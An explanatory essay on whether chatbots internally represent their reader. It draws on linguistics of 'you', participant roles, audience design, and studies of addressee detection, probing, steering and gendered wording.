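# Whether a language model represents its reader, and how to tell that from the grammar of "you"

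## Readers, addressees and what it means to represent one

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and their replies are full of the second person, as in "you might try", "have you checked the cable?" and "let me know if you need more". The model may have some internal representation of whoever is reading, but the word "you" is poor evidence for it, because any sentence with "you" in it implies an addressee. A "You are here" notice is addressed to everyone who stops in front of it, though it contains no representation of any of them.

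Whether a language model represents its reader is partly a question about language and partly about how the model works internally. Linguists, psychologists and sociologists studied the language question long before chatbots existed, by asking who takes part when someone speaks or writes. The question about the model belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines a model's internal calculations to find out what produces its output.

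### From a request to a reply

Suppose a teacher types this into a chatbot: "Explain to my class of seven-year-olds why the moon changes shape."

Software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the list for every token and mixes in numbers from the tokens before it, so in the upper layers the list at "shape" can also reflect "moon" and "seven-year-olds". These lists are the model's activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model in which each list holds 5,120 numbers.

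At the last token, the model turns its final list into a score z for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities with the rule p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which makes them all positive and makes them add up to 1. Software picks a token using these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again for the next token until the reply ends.

A model trained only to predict general text might continue the teacher's request with a second classroom exercise. To make a chatbot, developers train the model further on conversations in a fixed format, where special pieces of text called role markers label each turn as the user's or the model's. The software puts a user marker before the teacher's request and a model marker after it, normally without showing her either, and the most likely continuation is then an answer. The user marker doesn't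 indicate who the user is, and would be the same for a child, a physicist or another program. Anything more specific about the teacher has to come from cues, meaning whatever in the input gives evidence about the reader. The cues in her request include her mention of a class of seven-year-olds and her plain adult English.

Researchers look for traces of such cues in the activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from those numbers. Suppose they have a few thousand conversations labeled with the user's age group. From each conversation they take the list of activations x at one layer and one token. The probe learns a list of weights θ of the same length and computes p = σ(x·θ). The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. If p is high for children and low for everyone else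 on conversations not used in training, the activations carry information about age. Chen and colleagues trained probes of this kind for four user attributes.

A successful probe does not show whether the model uses the information. Researchers can test this by steering the model. They choose a list of numbers v that points in the direction of "child", which may be the probe's own weights, and add it to the activations during a run, so that x becomes x + N·v, where N is the strength of the push. If the replies shift toward what one would write for a child while the prompt is unchanged, that is evidence that the model's output depends on this direction in its activations.

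### Who is there when a model writes "you"

The teacher wrote the request and receives the reply, so she is the actual reader. The children are the intended audience because the explanation is for them, although they may never see the chat window. The grammatical addressee is the participant implied by a second-person form, a command or a direct question. It is the teacher in "You could start with a ball and a lamp" and a child in "Have you noticed that the moon is sometimes as thin as a banana?" Many replies would address both, with a line of advice for the teacher followed by a script for the class. The model could also write a short play in which a child asks the moon, "Why do you keep changing?", and the addressee of that question would be the moon. The grammatical addressee is part of the sentence, so it would be there even if the teacher closed the window before the reply arrived.

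The usual terms for such cases come from sociology. In *Forms of Talk*, Goffman (1981) objected to describing talk as one speaker and one hearer. In the essay "Footing", he distinguished hearing words from having an official place in the conversation, which he called ratified participation. Someone can have that place without listening, or listen without having it. The speaker usually addresses one of the ratified participants and leaves the others unaddressed. Beyond them are bystanders, whom the participants can perceive and who may overhear a little or a lot. Eavesdroppers go out of their way to listen. Goffman thought that bystanders were usually present in ordinary life.

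The reply to the moon request can also have overhearers. A colleague who reads it over the teacher's shoulder is a bystander in Goffman's sense, and an employee of the chatbot company who later reads stored conversations is closer to an eavesdropper. Both read the word "you" without taking it to refer to themselves.

The psychologist Herbert Clark built on this scheme in *Using language* (1996). In his example, Alan asks Barbara, "Did you see my dog run by here?" while Connie is part of the conversation and Damon is within earshot. Barbara is the addressee and has to answer. Connie is a side participant, and Alan has to make sure that she follows what he is asking and sees that the question is for Barbara. Damon is an overhearer, whom Alan owes nothing and could even shut out by asking about "you-know-what". These roles affect how Barbara and Damon understand the question, because Barbara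 can assume that Alan worded it so that she would understand, while Damon can't assume that Alan did the same for him.

One of Clark's examples closely resembles the teacher's case. He dictates a letter to his secretary, Annie, for his friend Ed, and says "I'll see you Saturday". Annie is listening, but "you" refers to Ed. Clark describes this as two layers of activity, an actual conversation with Annie and, on top of it, a message to Ed. A script for the class has the same structure. The chatbot answers the teacher on the lower layer, and the text addresses the children on the upper one. The teacher reads and understands "Have you noticed the moon?", but the question is for the children.

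In speech, people use their eyes and voices to keep these layers apart. Goffman borrows an observation of a first-grade teacher who calls for everybody's attention, explains what will happen at assembly, and then tells one child, "Don't wiggle your legs." On paper, the three remarks look like a single speech, and a reader could easily miss the change of addressee. A language model that handles only text receives just the written words. If it distinguishes the teacher from her class, it has to do so from wording and layout.

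The children are harder to classify. They take no part in the chat, but the explanation is for them, so it would be odd to class them with the colleague at the teacher's shoulder. Scholars of fiction have had the same difficulty with film audiences, since the characters speak to one another but the film is for the viewers. Messerli surveys the competing frameworks and finds that some treat viewers and readers as ratified participants and others as overhearers. For the moon example, it is enough to call the children the intended audience and to keep that role separate from the grammatical addressee, since the two are only sometimes the same.

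Writers and broadcasters have a less definite audience than the teacher has. Goffman points out that broadcasters on the radio often address imagined listeners in a style suited to conversation with one person. In Clark's account, newspaper reporters write for a type of person, such as the reader of the *New York Times*, and may know only a few of their actual readers. So people can produce fluent second-person language without addressing a particular individual. They still have some notion of their audience, however, and the question is whether a model needs even that.

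### Audience design and its assumptions

Clark and Thomas Carlson coined the term *audience design* for the way speakers fit their words to particular listeners. *Audience design in meaning and reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982) explains it through common ground, the knowledge and beliefs that speaker and listener take themselves to share. People estimate their common ground from the communities they both belong to, their shared experiences, and what has already come up in conversation. A chatbot and a teacher have no shared experiences, but the model can use what the teacher has typed so far and guesses about what primary-school teachers generally know.

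Listeners rely on audience design too. In a demonstration that Clark and Murphy describe, a researcher showed Stanford students a photograph of President Ronald Reagan next to his budget director, David Stockman, who was much less well known. When asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", students named Reagan. When asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", only two of 20 took the question to be about Reagan. The researcher said "this man" in both questions, and the students worked out which man was meant from what the researcher seemed to expect them to know.

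The experiment is about human listeners, so it bears on chatbots mainly through their users. People who read a reply tend to interpret it as designed for them, and there is little reason to think they stop doing so when the author is a program. Their sense that the reply was meant for them therefore comes partly from their own interpretation.

To say that a language model performs audience design is to assume that it represents its reader, because the term describes a speaker who has beliefs about a listener and acts on them. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak 2025) argues more broadly that the leading theories of how people communicate rest on assumptions about human speakers that suit predictive systems badly. The ordinary sense of "addressee" has the same problem, since for Clark an addressee is someone whom the speaker is trying to get to understand. "Grammatical addressee" depends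 only on the form of the sentence, and "actual reader" only on where the output goes, so both can be assigned without first deciding whether the model has any intentions.

### Four claims and a working definition

People who say that a chatbot "knows who it's talking to" may mean any of four things. In rising order of strength, they are:

1. The model handles second-person grammar.
2. Its activations carry information about the reader.
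3. It holds a state that stands for the reader as one participant.
4. It is aware of the reader.

Evidence for a weaker claim is not yet evidence for a stronger one. A model handles the grammar if its uses of "you", its commands and its questions are well formed and fit together. It could do this for the moon request even if its activations contained nothing specific about the teacher. The activations may also contain information about her that the model doesn't use, just as a postmark shows where a letter came from even if nobody looks at it.

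For a state to represent the teacher as one participant, it has to group the facts about her and keep them separate from the facts about her class. She is an adult, she wrote the request and she will read the reply, while her pupils are seven years old. The link between an attribute and a particular participant is called binding. If a model's activations registered "seven years old" but didn't bind it to anyone in particular, the model might answer the moon request as if the teacher were seven, with "Great question! Ask a grown-up to help you find the moon tonight."

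Awareness requires still more, though what else it requires is disputed. Emily Bender and colleagues reject even the weaker claim that a language model's text is based on a model of the reader's state of mind.

In the sense used here, a state in a model's activations represents something about the reader when it meets three conditions: the state carries that information, the output depends on the state, and the state can be wrong. A car's fuel gauge meets all three. Its reading varies with the fuel level, the low-fuel warning depends on the reading, and a faulty gauge can show half full when the tank is empty. The definition requires neither consciousness nor great accuracy. Chen and colleagues compare their readout of a model's user attributes to early fuel gauges, which swung with the car's motion but could still show a driver whether any fuel was left.

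The condition about error matters most. Suppose a retired engineer types the teacher's sentence word for word. If the model represents its reader as a teacher, that representation is wrong, and the error should show in the reply, perhaps as advice on keeping a class quiet. But the same state might represent only wording typical of teachers, in which case it is correct, because the engineer did use that wording. The two descriptions agree as long as nobody but teachers writes this way.

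To choose between these descriptions, we have to look at what else triggers the state and how the model uses it. If only the one phrase triggers it, the state is a record of that phrase. "Teacher" is the better description if a stated occupation, a question about marking homework and a mention of parents' evening all lead to the same state, and that state then affects replies on subjects unrelated to school.

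## What the grammar of "you" supplies by itself

The weakest of the four claims is that a model handles second-person grammar. This is easy in English, because a writer can use "you" correctly while knowing nothing about the reader. It is harder in many other languages, and even in English it becomes difficult in a conversation among several people.

### A fixed rule and a changing referent

David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977) gave an influential account of indexicals, words such as "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow" whose referent depends on the context of use. Kaplan distinguished a word's character, the rule that every competent speaker knows, from its content, what the rule picks out on a particular occasion. The rule for "I" is that it refers to the speaker or writer. John Perry's *Indexicals and Demonstratives* gives the matching rule that "you" refers to the person the speaker is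 addressing.

We can write a context as a list c = (s, a, t, p), with a speaker s, an addressee a, a time t and a place p. The character of "I" is the function I(c) = s, and the character of "you" is the function you(c) = a. When the teacher types "Can you make it shorter?", s is the teacher and a is the chatbot. When the chatbot replies "You could leave out the lamp", they swap roles, so "you" refers to the teacher. The function is the same both times, and it returns the addressee from the context without containing any description of her. Kaplan also argued that an indexical contributes the person herself to what a sentence expresses, so the reply can be about the teacher without describing her.

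Philosophers disagree about how context determines who the addressee is. "I" refers to the speaker even if he believes he is someone else, whereas with "that" a speaker usually has to point at something or have it in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* treats "you" as a test case between the two, since the speaker's intention to address someone plausibly helps determine who the addressee is. If it does, whether a chatbot's "you" strictly refers to anyone depends on whether the model has intentions, which is an open question. If public facts such as whose turn it is are enough, "you" refers to the teacher whether or not the model has intentions. The sentence is grammatical on both views.

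Kaplan's example of a recorded message comes close to the chatbot's situation. When an answering machine plays "I am not here now", "now" refers to when the caller hears it. A "you" on the same tape would presumably refer to whoever is calling. The speaker needed to know only that someone would call.

### Uses that pick out no particular reader

Kaplan set aside some uses of these words, and in a footnote he left open the awkward case of the proverb "Never put off until tomorrow what you can do today", where "you" means anyone. The reply about the moon could contain the same generic "you" in "You can't see a new moon because its bright side faces away from us", right beside "You could start with a ball and a lamp", where the same written word refers to the teacher.

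Written language has many other second-person forms that address no particular person. "Beat the eggs" is an instruction to whoever is cooking. A company writes one form letter, and "your parcel" refers to a different parcel in each copy. In a novel, the narrator who says "dear reader" may be as fictional as the reader the phrase implies. A model that learns from such texts can pick up these forms without representing an audience, because the text it has to predict is the same whoever the author had in mind.

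Quotation marks also change who "you" refers to. If the teacher writes *The principal told Ms. Lopez, "You will teach the moon unit,"* then "you" refers to Ms. Lopez. If the teacher writes *The principal told Ms. Lopez that you will teach the moon unit*, then "you" refers to the chatbot, although that would be an odd thing to say. On Kaplan's account, only quotation can make an English indexical such as "you" take its reference from someone else's context.

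Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, tested whether models follow this rule. They used 100 sentences for each of four words, "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". Each sentence appeared in four versions, with or without quotation marks and after a story that favored either the right or the wrong reading, for a total of 1,600 questions with two possible answers each. One story describes Peter as an arrogant student and ends with "Peter says that I am smart." The story suggests that Peter is praising himself, but grammatically "I" can only refer to the narrator.

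Four leading models of 2024 averaged 99% on "I" without quotation marks. They did worse on "you", especially when the story suggested the wrong answer, and worse still when "you" was inside quotation marks. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 92% on unquoted "you" but fell to the level of the others on quoted "you". The models seem to have relied more on what made sense in the story than on the punctuation, which determines who the pronoun refers to. GPT-4o wrote the test items and the researchers checked a quarter of them, so some of the errors may be due to faulty questions, and newer models may do better. Still, a chatbot that never misuses "you" in its own replies may not have learned the rule in general.

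### Languages that require more from the writer

English uses the same "you" for a child, a judge and a crowd. Of the 51 languages in *MASSIVE* (2022), a dataset of requests to virtual assistants, 21 distinguish a familiar "you" from a formal one, as French does with *tu* and *vous*. Eight more have further levels, such as an honorific. In another seven, polite speakers leave the pronoun out.

Hebrew and Arabic speakers also have to choose by gender. In Hebrew, "you" is *atah* to a man and *at* to a woman, and in standard Arabic it is *anta* or *anti*. In the most familiar style of Basque, the verb can show the listener's gender even when the sentence has no word for "you". "The train has arrived" is normally *Trena etorri da*, but in this style it becomes *Trena etorri duk* to a male friend and *Trena etorri dun* to a female one.

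To produce such forms, a model has to settle how many people it is addressing, how familiar or respectful to be, and sometimes whether the addressee is a man or a woman. The surrounding words are often enough to decide this. In the worked examples in *Interactive-Chain-Prompting* (2023), a study of translation systems that ask for missing context, "you" is formal for a customer whom a character greets as "Mr." and for a doctor whom the speaker has just met, but informal when the speaker is recalling a funny childhood memory. Some words allow only one form. *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context* (2019) collected sentences that could take either form, so it excluded those with "your honour" or "officer", which require the polite form, and those with "mom" or "dude", which require the familiar one.

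Without such a cue, a system can fall back on a default. *Using natural language prompts for machine translation* (2022) shows Google Translate using the informal Spanish *tú* for an English sentence with "you", then switching to the formal form once the researchers added a prompt to the input. In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026), most models also defaulted to masculine forms where the English did not specify gender, though one model often used feminine forms.

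Defaults don't guarantee consistency. *DiaBLa* (2019) compared two systems translating English dialogue into French, only one of which could see the previous sentence. When both sentences contained *tu* or *vous*, the system without context kept the same pronoun 76 times out of 134, and the one with context did so 83 times out of 128. The samples are too small for the difference to be statistically significant. French speakers complained about the switching, which suggests that readers notice when a system doesn't keep track of them.

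A chatbot can also copy the user. If the teacher writes to it in French with *tu*, it can answer with *tu*. Copying a gender is slightly harder. A Polish woman who writes *zrobiłam* ("I did") has marked herself as female, and the reply needs *zrobiłaś* ("you did"), which keeps the feminine but changes the person. The change of ending is regular, and any collection of Polish dialogues would illustrate it. Dawidek (2026), in *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish*, offers the interpretation that models often mirror the user's forms even when choosing a gender for their own "I", but did not measure how often this happens.

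A model may therefore use the correct masculine form for a male user by default, and the correct feminine form after *zrobiłam* by copying, so neither is more than weak evidence that it represents the user. A feminine form would be more interesting if the model chose it because the user had mentioned her pregnancy ten messages earlier, but even then the model might have learned only that "pregnant" tends to come before feminine endings.

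### How a chat model can get "you" right from position

Role markers make the English case easier still. A model can learn to use them in three steps.

The general training text contains many dialogues. One person writes, "I've lost my keys," and another answers, "Where did you last have them?" A model predicts the second line better if it has learned that "I" and "my" tend to become "you" and "your" after a change of speaker.

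Second, in the marked conversations that developers use to train chatbots, "you" in a reply nearly always refers to the user and "I" to the assistant.

Third, when the model replies to the teacher, it can use both the marker before its turn and her words. If she wrote "my class", it can give "your class" a high score.

With only two roles, the rule is addressee(user) = model and addressee(model) = user. This is Kaplan's function with the person a replaced by a label, which is the same for every user. The rule has to work in both directions because users also call the model "you". In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), they did so more often from their second message on, having tended to open with an impersonal command. In a typical chat log, then, "you" changes its referent with every turn, and the markers show whether it refers to the user or the model.

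This shows that position would be enough for a correct "you", but it doesn't show that models rely on position alone. They must use other information when position gives the wrong answer. If the teacher pastes in an email from a parent and asks for a reply, the "you" in the draft has to be the parent, even though the draft still comes after a model marker. Here the request and the greeting "Dear Mr. Novak" show who "you" refers to.

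### "Mine" and "yours" across a table

Taking away the chat format shows how much it contributes. Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, gave people and seven models that handle both images and text a scene in which a boy and a girl stand on opposite sides of a table with four objects on it. The participant plays one of the characters and states that character's preference or the other's. In the vocabulary task, they choose the right name for an object, such as "the boat". In the possessive task, each character owns the objects nearest to them, and the options are "I prefer mine", "I prefer yours", "You prefer mine" and "You prefer yours". The demonstrative task replaces "mine" and "yours" with "this one" and "that one". Guessing would be right 25% of the time in each task.

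Each task had 120 human participants, and the models did 6,144 trials per task. For the models, the researchers marked the target object with a green square and stated who was speaking and who was looking at the object. Most models came close to people on vocabulary. On possessives, people scored 93% and the best model, Llama-4-Scout, scored 85.7%. On demonstratives, people scored 83% and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 70.2%.

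The researchers then removed the information about which character the model was supposed to be. The three strongest models got worse, as expected if they had been using it, while the other four barely changed. When instructed to work through who was speaking, who had the preference and who owned the object, the three strongest models came close to human accuracy on possessives, but demonstratives remained difficult.

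In a chat, the format marks which turns are the model's. In the table scene, the model has to take on a role from a description and work out the pronouns itself, and in 2025, models that were fluent in chat still made mistakes. Dong and colleagues warn that their test doesn't measure a general ability to understand other minds, but the results suggest that using "you" correctly in conversation and using it correctly from an assigned point of view are partly separate skills.

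### Working out who is being addressed in a group

Once a third person joins the conversation, "the other one" no longer identifies the addressee. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of ten four-person meetings with 4,051 utterances. For each utterance, a system had to decide whether the speaker was addressing one participant, the group, or nobody specific.

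| Method | Correct addressee, all ten meetings |
|---|---|
| Always answering "the group" | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 models, text only | 47.3% to 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with sound and video | 55.7% |
| Simple trained classifier | 56.4% |

The classifier at the bottom used only who was speaking, who had spoken just before, and a few features of the wording, such as its length and whether it contained "you". Nobody would say it represents the people in the room, yet it did about as well as Gemini, though it had the advantage of being trained on other meetings from the same collection.

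Twelve people did the same task on two of the meetings and got 66.6% right, against 61.4% for Gemini. The participants were not native English speakers, so the true gap may be larger. Without the earlier conversation, Gemini's score fell to 38.3%, so it evidently identified the addressee mostly from the discussion rather than the form of the sentence.

Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, studied a case where the model may not be the addressee. They generated 40 conversations between two people and an AI agent in a virtual room, 1,200 turns in all, and the agent had to decide at each turn whether to respond. In 880 turns the addressee was clear, for instance because the speaker used a name. The other 320 were lines like "What time does that place close?", which could have been meant for either listener. A hidden plan assigned half of these to the agent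 and half to the other person, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Two of the three models they tested, Qwen3.6 and Mistral Small 3.2, got over 98% of the clear turns right. The third, Nemotron 3, also responded to 61.9% of the turns that were plainly for the other person. A model that responded as it would in a two-party chat, where every message is for it, would behave roughly this way, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

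On the ambiguous turns, the researchers sometimes added a line of text about where each person was facing. This is how Qwen3.6 and Mistral did when they had the speaker's profile:

| Ambiguous turns | Qwen3.6, without → with the line | Mistral, without → with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker faces the assigned addressee (200) | 56.0% → 99.5% | 70.0% → 96.5% |
| Speaker faces the other listener (120) | 55.0% → 9.2% | 62.5% → 11.7% |

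The low scores in the second row are not as bad as they look, because the wording was ambiguous on purpose. Human annotators who saw only the words did no better than chance, so the facing direction was the best evidence available. It's more telling that Qwen3.6 hardly changed when the researchers told it that people sometimes look away from the person they are addressing and that it should go by the conversation when the cues conflict. It followed the speaker's direction on 81.7% of the conflicting turns, down from 90.8%. A line that names a target seems to work rather like a role marker, in that the model takes it as settling who is being addressed.

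### Grammatical person in the activations

These studies measure what models do and leave open whether a model has an internal state that distinguishes "I" from "you". *Grammatical Person Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) is a project on this question, meant to find out whether grammatical person corresponds to a direction in the activations and whether steering along that direction changes the output. The project page reports no results.

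The closest findings are about related grammatical features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a likely route for information about whether a noun is singular or plural. Information that "man" is singular arises at that word, and a later layer moves it to the last word before the verb, where the model uses it to choose the verb's form. Information about person could move in a similar way, but a separate experiment would have to test that.

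*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) compares a direction for pain built from first-person sentences with one built from the same sentences in the third person. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.73, 0.67 and 0.63 in three models. The directions therefore have a lot in common, presumably because both sets of sentences are about pain. But at nearly every layer, first-person pain registered more strongly than third-person pain, relative to neutral sentences in the same person.

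That comparison doesn't reveal how the models encode "you". *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) built a direction for pleasant and unpleasant states from first-person passages and lists switching to the second or third person as future work. A direction for "you" would be harder to interpret than one for pain, because the word refers to the model in the user's turns and to the user in the model's. Researchers would need to compare the same sentence in both kinds of turn to find out whether the direction represents the word itself or the participant it refers to.

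## How an answer can suit a reader the model does not represent

A reply to the moon request can be good for reasons that have little to do with pronouns. It may use words that seven-year-olds know, be short enough to read aloud, and need only a ball and a lamp. Users often take such a reply as a sign that the model has worked out who they are. It may have, but a model can also write one without any internal state that represents the reader.

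Researchers who study human speech are wary of the same inference. *How language production shapes language form and comprehension* warns that a listener's benefit is weak evidence that the speaker chose the words for that listener, because people also benefit from regular patterns that nobody designed to help them, such as the predictable path of a bouncing ball.

### Where a good fit can come from

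Developers usually train chatbots partly on human comparisons of replies, which makes the model more likely to write the kind of reply that raters prefer. Suppose that 70% of the people who send the moon request are teachers and 30% are parents, and that the raters judge as those people would. Teachers give a classroom activity a score of 0.9 and parents give it 0.3, so it averages 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. A bedtime explanation gets 0.5 from teachers and 0.9 from parents, so it averages 0.62. Training that maximizes the average score will favor the classroom activity for everyone who sends this text, and it will suit most of them. The model doesn't have to represent who the sender is to give this answer, because training has already averaged over the raters' preferences.

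A model can also copy the style of the prompt. Most texts keep to one style, so a model that has learned to continue text will tend to answer casual writing casually and technical writing technically. An astronomer who asks about the moon's "synodic period" will probably get an answer fit for an astronomer. People may do something similar. *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* (Horton and Brennan, 2016) describes the theory of interactive alignment, in which one speaker's words automatically make similar words more likely from the other. Its proponents hold that normal conversation doesn't routinely require either speaker to model the other's mind.

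Some topics interest mainly one kind of reader. Most people who ask about toilet training have a toddler, and most writing about it addresses parents. A reply that resembles this writing will suit a parent even if the model does not represent its reader. It will suit a novelist who only wants details for a scene less well.

If the prompt contains few cues, the model can write for a default audience, much as a newspaper reporter writes for a typical reader. A chatbot's default is presumably an adult with an ordinary education, which describes many of its users. This default fails the first condition for a reader representation, because a state that is the same for every reader carries no information about any of them.

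### Two readers who send the same text

Changing the reader and checking whether the answer changes does not show whether the model represents its reader.

Let R be the reader, X the input text and Y the output. X includes everything that the software passes to the model, such as earlier turns, the developer's instructions and any stored notes about the user. The model calculates the probabilities for Y from X alone, and the random choice of tokens doesn't depend on who is reading. It follows that

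P(Y | X, R) = P(Y | X).

Given the input X, the output Y is independent of the reader R. If the teacher and the retired engineer send the same text, they may get different replies because of the random choices, but the probability of any particular reply is the same for both. It follows that the output can't reveal more about the reader than the input did, or I(R; Y) ≤ I(R; X), where I is mutual information.

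This holds only if both readers use the same model with the same settings. If a company gives paying customers a larger model, the reader affects the answer through the choice of model. And if the software adds each user's name or location to the prompt, the inputs differ even when the users type the same words.

None of this shows that a model doesn't represent its reader. An advice columnist also knows her correspondents only through their letters. If two very different people sent her the same letter, she would have no grounds for answering them differently. She might still have a detailed picture of the writer, but it would be the same for both people and wrong for at least one of them.

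The input text determines the model's output probabilities even if the model does not represent its reader. The open question is whether the text affects the answer through a shared intermediate state, which many different cues can change and which in turn changes many aspects of the answer.

### Thirty links or eleven

Suppose any of five cues can suggest that a user is a child. She might give her age as eight, mention her bedtime, name a favorite cartoon, spell words as they sound, or say that her teacher set the question. Suppose also that a good answer to a child differs from one to an adult in six ways. It uses short words, keeps sentences short, explains technical terms, leaves out frightening details, suggests asking an adult to help with experiments, and doesn't recommend buying anything.

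Without Z, each of the five cues needs its own link to each of the six behaviors, for a total of up to 5 × 6 = 30 links. With Z, 11 links are enough, because five run from the cues to Z and six run from Z to the behaviors.

The difference affects what we should expect to observe. Let x_i be 1 if cue i is present and 0 if it isn't, and let y_j be the strength of behavior j. In the simplest case, separate links give

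y_j = Σ_i w_ij x_i,

where each of the 30 weights w_ij can have any value. With a shared state,

z = Σ_i a_i x_i and y_j = b_j z, so w_ij = a_i b_j.

The 30 effects now have to form a pattern. If a stated age affects sentence length twice as strongly as it affects word choice, the same ratio should hold for a mention of bedtime and every other cue.

A model with Z should also be able to suit its answer to combinations that never came up in training. If no one in the training text mentioned a bedtime and then asked how to do an experiment, the model could not have learned a separate link between that cue and the advice to ask an adult. With Z, it could still have learned from some conversations that bedtimes go with children, and from others that children should have help with experiments. Only a model with Z would then be expected to give the advice the first time someone mentioned a bedtime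 and asked about an experiment.

Shared states require fewer links than separate associations, which is some reason to expect training to produce them. Linking 100 cues directly to 200 behaviors could take up to 20,000 links, while connecting them through a single Z would take 300. But large models have billions of parameters and can store a great many separate associations, so the smaller number of links alone doesn't show that training produces shared states.

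Even a shared state might not represent the reader. It could represent a kind of text, such as writing for children, so an adult who asked for a bedtime story would trigger it too. It is also hard to be sure that a combination is new, because "bedtime" and "ask a grown-up" appear in many of the same books, and a model could link them directly. Some experiments therefore test for Z by changing the activations themselves.

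### Generic and particular adaptation in people

Psychologists met this problem with human speakers. In 1991 Gary Dell and Paula Brown distinguished generic adaptation, which helps listeners in general, from adaptation to a particular listener. Someone retelling a story might mention that a character cut bread with a saw, but not mention the tool if it was a knife. This helps almost any listener, since a knife is easy to guess and a saw isn't. The speaker may do this without thinking about the listener, because an unusual tool is also more likely to be on the speaker's mind. Leaving out the saw because the listener has a picture of it would be adaptation to a particular listener.

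Dell and Brown suspected that much of what seems tailored to a particular listener is generic. As Horton and Brennan summarize their view, what is easy for a speaker to say tends to be easy for a listener to understand. On this view, speakers use what they know about the individual listener mainly when a first attempt needs correcting.

To test such claims, researchers have to separate what the speaker knows from what the listener knows. If both can see a large triangle and a small one, "the large triangle" suits the listener whether or not the speaker considered what the listener could see. Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, called for stricter rules of evidence in this field. Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, had already used a design that separates the speaker's knowledge from the listener's. In the University of Edinburgh's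 *Common Ground*, which illustrates the design with triangles, the speaker describes one triangle while a smaller one is in view, and the listener can see the smaller one only in some cases. A speaker who plans for the listener should compare the two triangles only when the listener can see both. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers don't design their first plan for the listener, but seem to check it afterwards for violations of common ground.

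Brennan and Hanna (2009), in *Partner-specific adaptation in dialogue*, disagreed. They found no good evidence that early planning has to ignore the listener, and argued that speakers can adapt early if they have already worked out what the listener knows or needs. This can be as simple as the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the listener can see what the speaker is doing. Brennan and her colleagues call this a "one-bit" model of the partner.

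Galati and Brennan (2010), in *Attenuating information in spoken communication*, tested whether speakers tell a story differently to someone who has already heard it. Twenty speakers watched a Road Runner cartoon and told its story three times, twice to one listener and once to another. Each speaker therefore retold the story once to someone who had heard it and once to someone who had not. Speakers mentioned fewer events and used fewer words and less detail when retelling it to the listener who had already heard it. If they had shortened the story only because they had told it before, both retellings should have shrunk equally.

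The researchers then cut matching words out of the recordings and asked other people to rate their clarity from 1 to 5. Words from the first telling averaged 3.63, compared with 3.67 in the retelling to a new listener and 3.38 in the retelling to the original listener. The differences are small, but they suggest that whether the listener had already heard the story affected pronunciation as well as content, which is how a shared Z should behave. The speaker can also be wrong about what the listener has heard, as when someone tells a friend the same anecdote twice.

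Another experiment, which Horton and Brennan describe, shows why repetition can't explain everything. Two partners identified abstract figures for each other, and after several rounds they were calling one figure "the bell bottomed jumper". When one partner moved to a new partner, she hedged, saying it "looks like maybe a person jumping in the air". Back with her first partner, she easily returned to a short description. If she had only been repeating what had worked last, she would have given the new partner the short name.

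People can represent their listeners, yet psychologists still don't accept a well-fitted sentence as proof that a speaker did so in a particular case. By the same standard, a well-fitted answer doesn't prove that a language model represents its reader. But such a representation could be very small. A single state for "the user is a child" would be enough if several cues changed it and several features of the answer depended on it.

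### Wording changed the answers and names did not

One way to look for such a state from the outside is to give a model two different cues to the same attribute. Van Koevering and Field (2026) did this for gender in *It's How You Ask*. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from a collection of chatbot conversations and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version used wording that linguists associate with women, including hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" and expressive adjectives. The other was more direct and used "I". These differences between men and women are averages, so many users of either sex write in the style associated with the other.

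With GPT-4 and three open models, the women-associated wording tended to produce plainer text, most clearly in emails and job applications. GPT-4's emails were also less formal, scoring 60.2 against 63.1 on a measure that rises with the share of nouns and similar words.

Van Koevering and Field then added "Sign off as" and a name to each request, using the ten most common women's and men's names in the 1990 US census. This is how easy the job applications were to read, on a scale where higher means easier:

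| | Woman's name | Man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Women-associated wording | 34.15 | 34.35 |
| Men-associated wording | 31.02 | 30.36 |

The wording made a difference of three to four points, and the name less than one. Names had no statistically significant effect on any measure of complexity for any type of document.

If an internal state for "the user is a woman" had made the answers plainer, a woman's name should have made them plainer too, provided that it changed that state. The name did not have this effect, which is what we would expect if the wording of a request directly affected the style of the answer. But the name may not have changed the state, because it belongs to whoever signs the letter, who may not be the user. An office assistant might request a letter for his boss to sign, and the model should not then treat the boss's name as his. "I'm Linda, and I need a cover letter"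 would have been a better test.

The wording effect is also hard to interpret. Simple copying doesn't seem to explain all of it, since longer prompts went with shorter responses, and the women-associated prompts were far more polite than the others but didn't get more polite responses. Still, a model could have learned that chatty requests usually get plain answers, a link between styles that doesn't involve gender. GPT-4 was also told to use more pronouns, including "you", in the women-associated versions, so those prompts may have addressed the chatbot more directly. In one of the paper's examples, the request "Let's compose an email together" gets a reply that opens with "I'd be happy to help you". An opening like that makes the response less formal even if the email after it is just as formal. Human judges also rated the women-associated rewrites less realistic than the others, at 3.35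 out of 5 compared with 4.33.

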